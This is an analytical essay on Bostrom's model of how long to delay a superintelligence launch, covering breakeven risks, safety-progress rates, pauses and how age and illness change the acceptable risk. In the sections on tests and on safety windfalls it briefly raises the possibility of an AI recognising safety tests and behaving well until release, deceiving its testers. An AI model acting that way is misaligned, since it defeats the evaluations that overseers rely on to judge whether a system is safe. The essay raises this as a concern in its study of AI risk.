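Bostrom considers what would happen if people could expect death rates to fall without superintelligence. Waiting would become less dangerous even before the new treatments arrived, because people would be more likely to live to see a later launch. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when AI would be much safer. The wait would carry about the same risk of death as less than 10 years does today. He presumably adds 5 years at the present death rate to 45 years at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to 9.5 years. At a present death rate of 2.5% a year, about 21% of people would die during the wait, compared with 71% if the rate didn't change.

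This is too optimistic, because slowing ageing by 90% doesn't reduce the death rate by 90%. A 60-year-old who almost stopped ageing would still have roughly a 60-year-old's chance of dying each year. The general point still holds, since that person's death rate would otherwise have risen steeply, but more people would die during the wait than Bostrom suggests.

He also models death rates that fall to 1 in 1,400 once superintelligence becomes possible but before anyone launches it. The best delay becomes longer, but not dramatically if people discount future years by 3% annually. At 1.5%, they should sometimes wait much longer, especially if AI is still very dangerous. Another reader cited these results in Bostrom's defense. DaystarEld replied that they show how the answer would change if death rates fell, but not how likely such a fall is, and that the main results rest on an implicit assumption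 that the chance is close to zero. Bostrom said he had nothing numerical to add.

As a rough estimate, suppose there is a 10% chance that ordinary research will eventually add the same 1,360 years, and that half of the people now alive will live long enough to benefit. This adds an average of 68 years to the 40 they can expect without superintelligence. If superintelligence would still add 612 years on average after a successful launch, and ordinary research would not succeed where superintelligence had failed, the breakeven risk falls from 94% to 1 − 108/652, or 83%. If ordinary research has a 50% chance of success, the breakeven risk is 42%. DaystarEld is therefore right that the chance of success through ordinary research matters, but it has to be fairly high to greatly change the choice between launching now and never launching.

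Present evidence doesn't suggest a high chance of greatly extending lives without superintelligence. Bostrom says progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but he hopes AI could speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence, which he considers another reason to pause AI development as late as possible, if at all. How much narrow AI could help is disputed. Amodei expects rapid progress because AI would do almost everything biologists do, which he contrasts with using AI as a tool for analysing data. A system that could do all of that might be nearly as dangerous as superintelligence. The drug-design tools behind rentosertib are much less worrying, but they have achieved far less than Amodei expects from such a system.

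Another possibility is cryonics, which means preserving people's bodies or brains at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. DaystarEld complained that the paper never mentions it. Another commenter noted that Bostrom's reasoning makes a good case for cryonics, since a small chance of a very long life is worth a lot to someone who will otherwise certainly die, and a failed preservation doesn't kill anybody else. If cryonics gave a person a 5% chance of living another 1,360 years, it would add 68 years on average and lower that person's breakeven risk to 83%, as in the example of ordinary research.

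Reviving people preserved by cryonics might require superintelligent AI. If so, cryonics would be useless unless someone eventually launched a superintelligence. But it would be a reason to delay the launch until AI was safer, because people who died during the wait would still have a chance of revival. A catastrophe would presumably destroy that chance too.

Bostrom agreed that better cryonics would be a reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, and have for decades. But hardly anyone signs up, and he thinks the social obstacles are formidable, partly because people would wake up cut off from the lives they had known. Cryonics therefore does little to change the calculation for humanity as a whole. Low uptake and social obstacles are weaker reasons for an individual who wants to live for 1,400 years to dismiss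 it, since that person can sign up without exposing anyone else to a risk of death.

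## How long is it worth waiting for AI to become safer?

If a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 40%, waiting that year is better than launching at once. But people shouldn't necessarily wait until AI is safe, because some of them die every year and later years of research may remove less risk than the first. Bostrom looks for the date at which further waiting starts to do people alive today more harm than good.

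### Finding the best date

His simplest timing model counts only years of life and assumes that AI becomes safer at a steady rate. Let p0 be the probability that a launch today would cause a catastrophe, and let g be the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which each year of waiting lowers that probability. At a rate of 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The continuous form of the rate is r = −ln(1 − g), or about 0.105 when g is 10%, and the risk after t years is

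p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt)

As before, the yearly mortality hazard is m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a success. If the launch comes after t years, a person alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

The first part of the formula counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success would bring. Waiting longer lowers the chance of living until the launch but raises the chance of success.

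E(t) stops rising when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

This is the launch-now threshold. If today's risk is already below it, people should launch immediately. Otherwise, the best delay is the time the risk takes to fall that far:

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0 / p*)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to reach it. The next table shows the results of shorter and longer waits.

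| Years of waiting | Chance of living until the launch | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 1 | 98% | 45% | 752 |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| 20 | 61% | 6% | 813 |
| 30 | 47% | 2% | 668 |

A 30-year wait would nearly eliminate the risk from AI, but it would be worse than launching today, because more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch. The exact date isn't critical, since any wait between 5 and 15 years gives people at least 875 years on average.

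If safety never improved, r would be zero and the threshold would be 97.1%, the same as the breakeven risk for launching now rather than never. Progress in safety of 10% a year lowers the threshold to 19%.

### Fast and slow progress

The table below shows the delays Bostrom calculates from his formula for different rates of safety progress, with one correction. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he prints a delay of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

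| Yearly fall in risk | Launch-now threshold | Best delay if risk is 20% | If risk is 50% | If risk is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
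| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting isn't worthwhile because people die faster than the risk falls. When it improves very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk, so waiting longer adds little. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a rate between these extremes. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 2.3% a year, and the best delay is longest, at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 7.6% a year.

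A short optimal delay can leave either a low or a high risk of catastrophe. If the risk falls by 90% a year, people should launch after 1.7 years, when it is 1%. If it falls by only 5% a year, they should launch after 8.8 years, even though the risk is still 32%, because too many of them would die waiting for a safer launch.

The steady percentage fall in risk is also an assumption. Under it, each year removes fewer percentage points of risk than the last, so waiting must eventually stop being worthwhile. Safety might instead depend on a single breakthrough. If researchers had a 5% chance each year of finding a method that cut the risk from 50% to 5%, each year of waiting would lower the expected risk by 2.25 percentage points until they found it. The best choice would then be either to launch immediately or to wait for the breakthrough, rather than to set a launch date in advance.

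Binder's 2021 model, which weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces until superintelligence can protect it, leads to a similar rule. If λ is the yearly chance that those dangers cause extinction and r is the yearly rate of safety progress, humanity should launch once the risk from AI has fallen to λ/(λ + r). With a λ of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%. Bostrom's formula is almost the same, but replaces λ with the 2.5% yearly chance that a person dies. This accounts for nearly all of the difference between Binder's 1% threshold and Bostrom's 19%.

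Binder concluded from this difference that publishing a new safety technique might increase the danger to humanity. The technique could lower the risk enough to tempt a selfish government to launch, but not enough to make the launch good for humanity. With the thresholds above, a technique that cut the risk from 30% to 10% would have this effect.

### Impatience and a better life

Many people value a year of life in the distant future less than next year. Bostrom represents this impatience with a yearly discount rate, ρ, which is separate from the chance of dying before then because the model already accounts for that. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as a year today. This rate is steep, but it tests the argument well because most of the benefit from a successful launch lies centuries ahead.

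Discounting shrinks the 1,400 years after a success to the equivalent of 33 years today, and the 40 years without a launch to 18. The breakeven risk between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The launch-now threshold becomes

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r)

With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is about 15%, and the best delay for a starting risk of 50% grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. Discounting matters much more when progress is slow. With progress of 0.1% a year, the best delay is 142 years for a 50% risk and 612 years for an 80% risk. For people alive today, these delays amount to never launching, because only 3% of them would survive 142 years at the model's constant death rate, and none would at real death rates.

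A better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect. If q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after, the value of living on without superintelligence is A = q0/(m0 + ρ), and the value of a success is C = q1/(m1 + ρ). The threshold is

p* = (1 − A/C) · (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r)

As life after launch gets better, C grows and A/C approaches zero, but the threshold cannot rise above (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r). With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, that limit is 34%, so people who faced a 50% risk should wait 3.6 years even if life after a success were infinitely good. A better life after launch makes ordinary life in the meantime matter less by comparison, but it also gives people more reason to make sure the launch succeeds. Even then, waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success faster than death and discounting reduce the value of a later launch.

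The table below gives Bostrom's best delays for a 50% risk. The last row adds his estimate of how much the value of extra years declines as life gets longer.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years count, no discounting | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
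| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, extra years worth less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

A higher discount rate can also shorten the best delay, because an impatient person who expects life to get much better wants the improvement sooner. If life after launch would be twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the best delay in the 10% column from 7.7 years to 5.7. If quality of life stayed the same, though, the same increase would lengthen the delay from 10.4 years to 12.5.

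These adjustments change the best delay less than the rate of safety progress does. In the 50% column, the best delay stays between 2.8 and 3.9 years whatever people think about the future. In the 1% column, it ranges from zero to 29 years, so someone who expects slow progress has to settle difficult questions about the value of a long life before choosing a date.

### Pausing after the system exists

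In the calculations so far, safety improves at the same rate before and after someone builds the dangerous system. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after the system is built. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods that might also work on stronger ones. Afterwards, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls this rapid progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to slow as researchers solve the easier problems.

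In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, then at 25% for one year, at 5% or 10% for the next five years, and at 2% after that. With the 5% rate, an initial risk of 50% would drop to 35% in under four months and to 26% after 1.3 years. Over the next five years, it would fall only to 20%.

This makes a short pause attractive. Bostrom calculates the best pause in eight scenarios that differ in how long it takes to build the system and how fast safety improves. The scenarios include a 3% discount rate, a doubling in quality of life and some caution about risk. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best pause ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years and is most often 1.3 years. For a 20% risk, it ranges from no pause to 1.3 years. For a 1% risk, no pause is worthwhile in any scenario.

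Most of these pauses end exactly when his assumed rate of safety progress drops, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. He chose those dates and rates for illustration, so the model doesn't provide independent evidence that a pause should last about a year. It does show that people should keep waiting while safety improves quickly and stop when progress slows, whenever that happens.

The windfall also creates a reason to build the system sooner. Bostrom considers a case in which the risk starts at 50% and would fall by 5% a year during the five years the system would normally take to build. He finds it would be best to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready.

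The advantage disappears if nobody pauses. The table below shows an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch in this case, calculated from his rates of safety progress and a 2.5% yearly hazard.

| | No pause before launch | 1.3-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system immediately | 50% | 72% |
| Take five years to build it | 54% | 68% |

Building quickly is the better choice only if developers are more than about 55% likely to pause once the system is built. This assumes they are equally likely to pause whether they build quickly or slowly. Companies that have raced each other may be less likely to pause than companies that have taken their time, which would weaken the case for speed. The calculation also assumes that racing doesn't make the system more dangerous, and that the system can't cause a catastrophe while researchers are studying it.

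Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from this model. Each half of the advice depends on the other, so someone who supports the fast approach without a credible plan for the pause is not following it.

He adds that nearly superintelligent systems could make the wait more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a war. If the yearly mortality hazard doubled once such a system was available, the best pause could be much shorter. If the system existed from the start and launching carried an 80% risk, the best pause would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. With a 50% risk, it would stay at 1.3 years.

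### Letting tests decide

It makes little sense to fix the length of a pause in advance if researchers can learn during it how dangerous the system is. Bostrom therefore also models a decision-maker who doesn't know the risk and initially considers 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker then revises the estimate and either launches or waits.

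A single such test at the start would lower the estimated risk from 50%, the average of the seven values, to about 20% if the system passed, or raise it to about 80% if it failed. A few passes can therefore justify an early launch, and repeated failures can justify a long delay. In the scenario where the system is available from the start and later progress is slow, Bostrom finds that the average wait is 1.4 years if the true initial risk is 1%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%.

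Tests can shorten or lengthen the average wait. In one scenario, they shorten it from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, they lengthen it from 1.5 years to 3, and the risk falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. The overall benefit is small, at most 3.6% of expected utility, partly because the tests he modeled were infrequent and crude, according to Bostrom.

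He stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers will act on the results. The tests must also show how a system would behave after release. A dangerous system that recognised the tests and behaved well until its release would pass more often than the model assumes, and each pass would make people more confident in its safety without good reason.

### What a year's delay costs

For humanity as a whole, a rough rule can replace most of these formulas. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.76% of the world's population. If the launch comes a year later, they are the ones who miss it. But they would have benefited only if it had succeeded, so they lose a chance of 1 − p, where p is the risk of catastrophe. Everyone else gains from the fall in risk. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about

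0.76 × (1 − p) percentage points

| Risk if launched now | One-year delay must cut it by | Two-year delay must cut it by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 1.5 points (impossible) |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 0.61 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8 points |

In September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown of one or two years. If it delayed the launch by the full two years, about 124 million people would die in the extra time. The delay would be worthwhile for present people if it lowered a 10% risk to 8.6%, or a 50% risk to 49.2%. Someone who thinks the risk is only 1% should reject a two-year delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Halving the speed of development for two years would delay the launch by only one year, so it would need to reduce the risk by half as much.

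These requirements are much easier to meet than those in Bostrom's models. His 2.5% hazard is more than three times the world's present death rate, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With his hazard, a one-year delay would have to cut a 10% risk by about 2.25 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.68. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 20% with his hazard, or about 7% at the actual death rate. Death rates rise as people age, so the rule is unsuitable for delays of several decades.

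It also assumes that a successful launch would save nearly everyone who was about to die. Therapies would take some years to arrive, but this hardly affects the loss from delay, because postponing the launch by a year would postpone the therapies by a year too. Doubt about whether they would work matters more. Suppose a success has only an even chance of producing therapies, and they add 20 years of life. People who die during the delay then lose an average of 10 years that a success would have given them, whereas the average person would lose 50 in a catastrophe, including the 40 they already expect. The delay is then worthwhile with only a fifth of the risk reduction shown in the table. People who expect AI to give them centuries of life therefore have more reason to hurry than people with modest hopes for it.

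### How much safety would a delay buy?

Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99% a year rather than estimating the actual rate. The best delay depends more on this rate than on any other number in the model, except perhaps the initial risk. Nobody has measured it, and people who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about what researchers would do with the time.

The case for a long delay is strongest if the risk today is extremely high. Bostrom says Yudkowsky and Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom and propose an indefinite ban. They seem to want someone to build it eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced far more intelligent researchers. This would probably take decades, but it could still be the best plan for people now alive. If the risk were 99% today and 10% in 30 years, and people had a 2.5% chance of dying each year in the meantime,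 47% would survive the wait and 42% would live to see a successful launch, compared with 1% if someone launched today. People alive today could then expect an average of more than 600 more years of life, compared with 14 from an immediate launch and 40 if nobody ever launched.

A long delay could also give society time to change. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that without advanced AI, people would soon develop much safer technologies that made humanity better at governing itself. If so, more careful governments and companies would help reduce the risk, even if AI safety research made little progress.

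Bostrom's best argument against an early delay is that researchers can't yet study the system that will matter. They don't know its algorithms or architecture, so much of their work may be irrelevant. Waiting a year now could improve safety less than examining the finished system for a few months. Waiting now might even make things worse if better hardware led to a sudden jump in AI capability afterwards. On this view, any pause should come later.

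But the argument depends on people keeping control of the finished system while they study it, and on the developers being willing to stop. Someone who expects the system to deceive its testers, or its owners to deploy it immediately, can't count on the windfall. For that person, slow safety progress now may be the only kind available. However, someone who doubts that anyone will pause at the last moment should also doubt that an early pause would hold, although a government that acts early has more time to negotiate one.

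For a short delay, the dispute may matter less than it seems. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should accept a one-year delay if it removes 0.8% of that risk. A year of serious work on an unsolved problem would probably achieve more than that, unless the delay had harmful side effects. But for someone who puts the risk at 5%, the year has to remove about 14% of that risk, and a reasonable person could doubt that it would.

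### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. In addition to the secret military programmes, jump in AI capability and drift towards totalitarianism already mentioned, he fears that work could move to less careful developers or less cooperative states. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. A pause could cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another. It would also leave them exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, without better AI to help.

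Some of the harms could occur even if nobody paused. If campaigners warn of disaster and none occurs, people may ignore later warnings. The campaign might also provoke the AI industry into opposing safety research, lead to rules that create paperwork without reducing risk, or draw governments' attention to the military value of AI. Some supporters might turn to violence. If a pause came too early, people could decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent.

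He concedes that a campaign for a pause could have good side effects, such as more money for safety research. But he gives no probabilities for the harms and makes no similar list of what could go wrong if developers raced ahead, so his list of harms can't show that a pause would be bad on balance. Because a pause could do harm, though, the formulas should subtract the expected harm from the rate of safety progress.

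Even a small chance that a pause would backfire can make it not worthwhile. Suppose a one-year pause would normally lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, but would raise it to 30% if it backfired. The pause must cut the expected risk by at least 0.61 percentage points to be worthwhile, so the chance of its backfiring must be below about 12%. If a successful pause would lower the risk to 15%, the pause could be worthwhile even with an almost 30% chance of backfiring.

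The danger also depends on who arranges the pause. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, military exemptions and delay beyond the point where waiting makes sense. A strictly enforced global ban would stop developers from moving abroad, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to stop their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the computers were idle.

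The pause he prefers may be shorter than the delay that his analysis supports. He writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A lead that short might cover the first 3.6 months of rapid safety progress in his model, but not the 1.3-year delay that is most often optimal at a 50% risk. A pause that long would require competitors or governments to cooperate, which would bring many of the dangers he lists.

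## How does the acceptable risk change with age and health?

Bostrom's timing models calculate the best delay for someone with 40 years left to live and a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Hardly anyone fits both assumptions. Americans with 40 years left are about 40 years old and have roughly a 0.2% chance of dying this year, while those with a 2.5% chance are in their early seventies and have about 14 years left. Bostrom accepts that old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch, but he gives no figures by age. We can estimate the effect of age by putting real death rates into his formulas.

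### Breakeven risk by age

A life table shows how many more years people of each age can expect to live. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* uses American death rates from 2023 and gives a newborn boy 75.8 years. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, a copy of the Social Security table for 2021, gives him 73.5, because COVID was still killing many people. The 2021 table gives 60-year-old men another 20.4 years and women of that age 23.7.

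These are period tables, which assume that people will face one year's death rates for the rest of their lives. They therefore leave out future medical progress and probably underestimate how long young people will live. A cohort table avoids this problem by following a real group of people from birth until all have died. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) notes that a complete cohort table requires data from many years. Nobody can therefore complete one yet for people now alive.

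The table below shows the breakeven risk between launching now and never launching, assuming that only years of life count and that the therapies arrive immediately. It uses rounded American figures for both sexes combined.

| Age | Years left | Success gives 1,400 years | Success adds 75 years | Success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 | 95.9% | 56% | 26% |
| 40 | 40 | 97.1% | 65% | 33% |
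| 60 | 23 | 98.4% | 77% | 47% |
| 80 | 9 | 99.4% | 89% | 69% |
| 90 | 4 | 99.7% | 95% | 83% |

If success brings 1,400 more years of life, age matters only to people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. At a 97% risk, a launch gives everyone 42 expected years. Without it, a 20-year-old can expect 58 more years, a 40-year-old 40, and a 90-year-old about 4, so only the 20-year-old loses by the launch. At any risk below 95%, all three gain.

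If success adds only 20 years of life, age affects the decision at levels of risk many people consider realistic. At a 50% risk, people should refuse the gamble until their early sixties and accept it afterwards. The difference between the sexes is small by comparison. On the 2021 figures, the breakeven risk at age 60 is 49% for a man and 46% for a woman, because she can expect to live three years longer.

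### The risk of dying this year

Age matters much more when people can choose the date of the launch. If μ is a person's own mortality hazard, which replaces Bostrom's 2.5% in the timing model, their launch-now threshold is

p* = (μ − m1) / (μ + r)

It doesn't include the number of years they have left, because someone who waits still expects a launch later and risks only dying before it happens. They also don't need to consider longer waits separately. Their yearly risk of dying rises with age, and each year of safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by less than the last, so if waiting one year isn't worthwhile, waiting ten isn't either.

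The next table shows the formula's results for Americans of different ages, with safety progress of 10% a year. The delays are based on assumed death rates that double between the ages of 20 and 40, rise fivefold every 20 years from 40 to 80, and triple between 80 and 90, roughly as they do in the United States.

| Age | Chance of dying this year | Launch-now threshold | Best delay if risk is 10% | Best delay if risk is 50% |
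|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 20.1 years | 27.6 years |
| 40 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.1 years | 18.5 years |
| 60 | 1% | 8% | 1.2 years | 10.2 years |
| 80 | 5% | 32% | None | 2.6 years |
| 90 | 15% | 58% | None | None |

If success brings 1,400 years of life, a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old have almost the same breakeven risk, which is the highest risk at which launching today is better than never launching. Both would accept even a 90% risk over never launching. But their launch-now thresholds, the highest risks at which launching today is better than waiting, differ about 200-fold. At a 10% risk, the 90-year-old should want the launch today, while the 20-year-old should want it in 20 years.

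### The objection to a constant hazard

Bostrom assumes a constant yearly risk of death. This overstates deaths during the short delays he mostly recommends, because people's actual risk stays low for decades and then rises steeply. Under his assumption, 22% of people would die within ten years. At the world's actual death rate, about 7% would die, or slightly more as today's population aged. A constant risk can match either the average number of years people have left or the number who die each year, but not both.

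This hardly affects his comparison between launching now and never launching, which depends on the years people have left, but it greatly changes the best time to launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for present people as a whole is 9.4 years with the death rate he assumes and 20 years with the actual one. The delay is about 16 years if their average death rate rises to 1.1% as they age. If the risk starts at 10%, launching immediately is best with his death rate, while waiting about four years is best with the actual one.

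DaystarEld made a similar objection, that Bostrom's paper was written from the perspective of someone over 60 with cancer. The complaint was mainly about other ways to extend life, but the description fits the 2.5% hazard well, since that is the yearly risk of death for an American of about 71. A defender of the paper replied that Bostrom openly discusses how the argument favours the old and sick. DaystarEld had already argued that acknowledging different groups doesn't help if the same model produces all the dates.

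Bostrom has a better defence in his own results. To represent a medical breakthrough before launch, he used an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,400, which is also close to the present risk for a healthy 20-year-old. Using that figure did not dramatically lengthen the best pauses, but he also assumed a 3% discount rate and a doubling in quality of life.

### When the young are impatient too

Those two assumptions bring the ages much closer together. The table below puts different hazards into the threshold formula that includes them.

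| Chance of dying this year | Threshold if only years count | With 3% discounting and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (age 20) | 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.76% (world average) | 6% | 16% |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's model) | 19% | 25% |
| 5% (age 80) | 32% | 35% |
| 15% (age 90) | 58% | 58% |

At a 3% discount rate, postponing a successful launch by a year reduces its value to people by 3%. The year of ordinary life they get in the meantime is half as good as a year after the launch, so it makes up for about half of the loss. The remaining loss of 1.5% a year is the same at every age. For a 20-year-old, it is fifteen times the annual risk of dying, so it is the main factor in the decision.

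For a 90-year-old, the value lost by postponing success is small compared with a 15% risk of dying. It is also lost only if the launch would have succeeded. At a 58% risk of catastrophe, the chance of success is 42%, so postponement loses 1.3% of the value of success on average. The extra year of ordinary life more than makes up for that, so the 90-year-old's threshold barely moves.

Neither assumption has much effect on the young by itself. Discounting alone leaves a 20-year-old's threshold below 0.3%, and a doubling in quality alone raises it only to 0.6%. A patient 20-year-old loses little if a better life of 1,400 years begins a decade late. Healthy young people have a tiny risk of dying while they wait, so the case for them to accept a risk of several percent now depends on impatience for a better life.

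### A dispute between two forum users

In an online discussion of whether to pause AI, one person in their mid-twenties said that slowing AI down was a great deal for them even from a purely selfish point of view, because they were unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. They would be much more opposed to slowing it down if they expected to die of old age within five years. Another person replied that a typical 25-year-old American man had a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, according to 2019 figures. This second person thought AI was about as likely to kill them over the same period, and that life would probably be much better if AI went well.

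Bostrom's hazard rate would give a 25-year-old a 39% chance of dying within 20 years, about nine times the real figure of 4.3%. Even the real figure was higher than the younger person had expected. They pointed out that many people who die young are already ill or have accidents, which AI might not prevent, and later estimated their own risk at 1.5–3%. They attributed 0.5 to 1 percentage points of that to chronic illness, where they expected AI to help most.

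Suppose superintelligence could arrive in 2 years with a 2% risk of killing everyone, or in 20 years with a 1% risk. In Bostrom's model, where a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life, waiting is better only for someone with less than about a 2.3% chance of dying during the extra 18 years. A typical young man's chance is nearly 4%, so he should want the earlier launch. Estimates for a healthier person range from below 2.3% to above it, so their best choice depends on details of their health that they can't know very precisely.

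However, this choice is between two low risks. If waiting 18 years would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, both should wait. Young people have little reason to accept a large risk that waiting would reduce, but they also gain little from a very long wait that removes only one percentage point.

### The coin flip at 55

The 55-year-old choosing between superintelligence now with a 50% risk and superintelligence in 70 years with a 1% risk would have to live to 125 to benefit from the later launch. A typical American of 55 has about 27 years left, and launching now offers 700 expected years, so the gamble looks overwhelmingly good.

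But the case leaves out every launch date in between. If the risk fell at a constant rate from 50% to 1% over 70 years, it would drop by about 5.4% of its current level each year. The 55-year-old would do best to wait about 13 years, until the risk was 24%. They would have an 86% chance of living that long, and could expect to live about 920 years in total. Even a completely selfish 55-year-old should therefore reject a launch at 50% risk if they can choose to launch when they are 68 instead.

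In another online discussion of the same point, one person said that "simple math" should make selfish people over 50 support faster AI development even at a 50% risk, since they would probably die within about 40 years otherwise. Another suggested they enjoy their fifties and take the gamble later, when they had less to lose. The first person's arithmetic shows that launching now is better than never launching. The reply is right about timing, provided that AI becomes safer in the meantime and launching later remains possible. With safety progress of 10% a year, a 50-year-old facing a 50% risk should wait about 14 years.

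Age doesn't determine what people want, either. Haggstrom, who is 58, finds the push to speed up AI development "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. An average American his age has about an 8% chance of dying before 65 from ordinary causes, so he would see AI as the greater threat over that period only if he put its risk higher. But his objection doesn't depend on this comparison, because he also cares about future generations and thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of most of humanity.

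### Who chooses the date

Because the threshold depends on age, the decision-makers' ages matter. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines that people who are neither very old nor very sick always control the launch. They might prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group of healthy people could have replaced them and found its own reasons to wait.

With real death rates, this effect could be large. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, a 40-year-old should plan to launch after 18.5 years, partly because they will be older and more likely to die of other causes by then. If 40-year-olds always made the decision, they would wait about 35 years, until the risk had fallen to 1.2%. The people who were 40 at the start would then be 75, and would have wanted the launch 17 years earlier.

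One commenter on Bostrom's paper feared that each use of his model would yield another delay, so that the launch never came. That won't happen as long as AI keeps getting safer, because the delay shrinks as the risk falls. A succession of decision-makers can postpone the launch well past the date that today's adults would choose, but they postpone it forever only if the risk stops falling while it is still higher than they would accept. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body.

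### A terminal illness at 40

Suppose a 40-year-old has cancer and a life expectancy of one year. If their risk of death stays constant over time, they have about a 63% chance of dying within the year. If safety improves by 10% a year, their launch-now threshold is 90%, compared with 1.2% for a healthy person of the same age. Illness can therefore raise the threshold more than 50 years of ageing does.

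This patient also doesn't need radical life extension. A drug that cured the cancer would give them 40 years of ordinary life, enough for a breakeven risk of 97.5% if the cure were certain and immediate. Many people who doubt that anyone will live for 1,400 years think AI could help cure cancer, so the patient's case for the gamble rests on more modest medical assumptions than the usual case.

But the cure has to come quickly. The next table assumes that a successful launch has an even chance of producing one.

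| Time from launch to cure | Patient's chance of living to receive it | Breakeven risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| 1 year | 37% | 88% |
| 2 years | 14% | 73% |
| 4 years | 2% | 26% |

If clinical trials and manufacturing take four years, the dying patient should accept only a slightly higher risk of catastrophe than a healthy 40-year-old who hopes for an extra 20 years. But if the cure also led to 1,400 years of life, even a 2% chance of receiving it would justify the patient in accepting a risk of about 93%.

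An illness that makes life worse without shortening it also raises the threshold, though by less. Suppose a 40-year-old in chronic pain has a normal life expectancy but values each year half as much as a healthy year. If a successful launch would cure the pain, their threshold at a 3% discount rate is 12%. For someone of the same age who expects no improvement in quality of life, it is about 1%.

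### The very old may be too late

Very old people seem to have the strongest reason to hurry only if the therapies arrive soon after the launch. The table below assumes a 50% chance that a successful launch produces therapies that add 20 years of life, and compares therapies that arrive immediately with therapies that arrive ten years later.

| Age | Years left | Chance of living ten more years | Breakeven risk, therapies at once | Breakeven risk, therapies in ten years |
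|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 | 99% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 40 | 97% | 20% | 20% |
| 60 | 23 | 86% | 30% | 27% |
| 70 | 15 | 71% | 40% | 32% |
| 80 | 9 | 40% | 53% | 31% |
| 85 | 6 | 20% | 63% | 25% |
| 90 | 4 | 5% | 71% | 11% |

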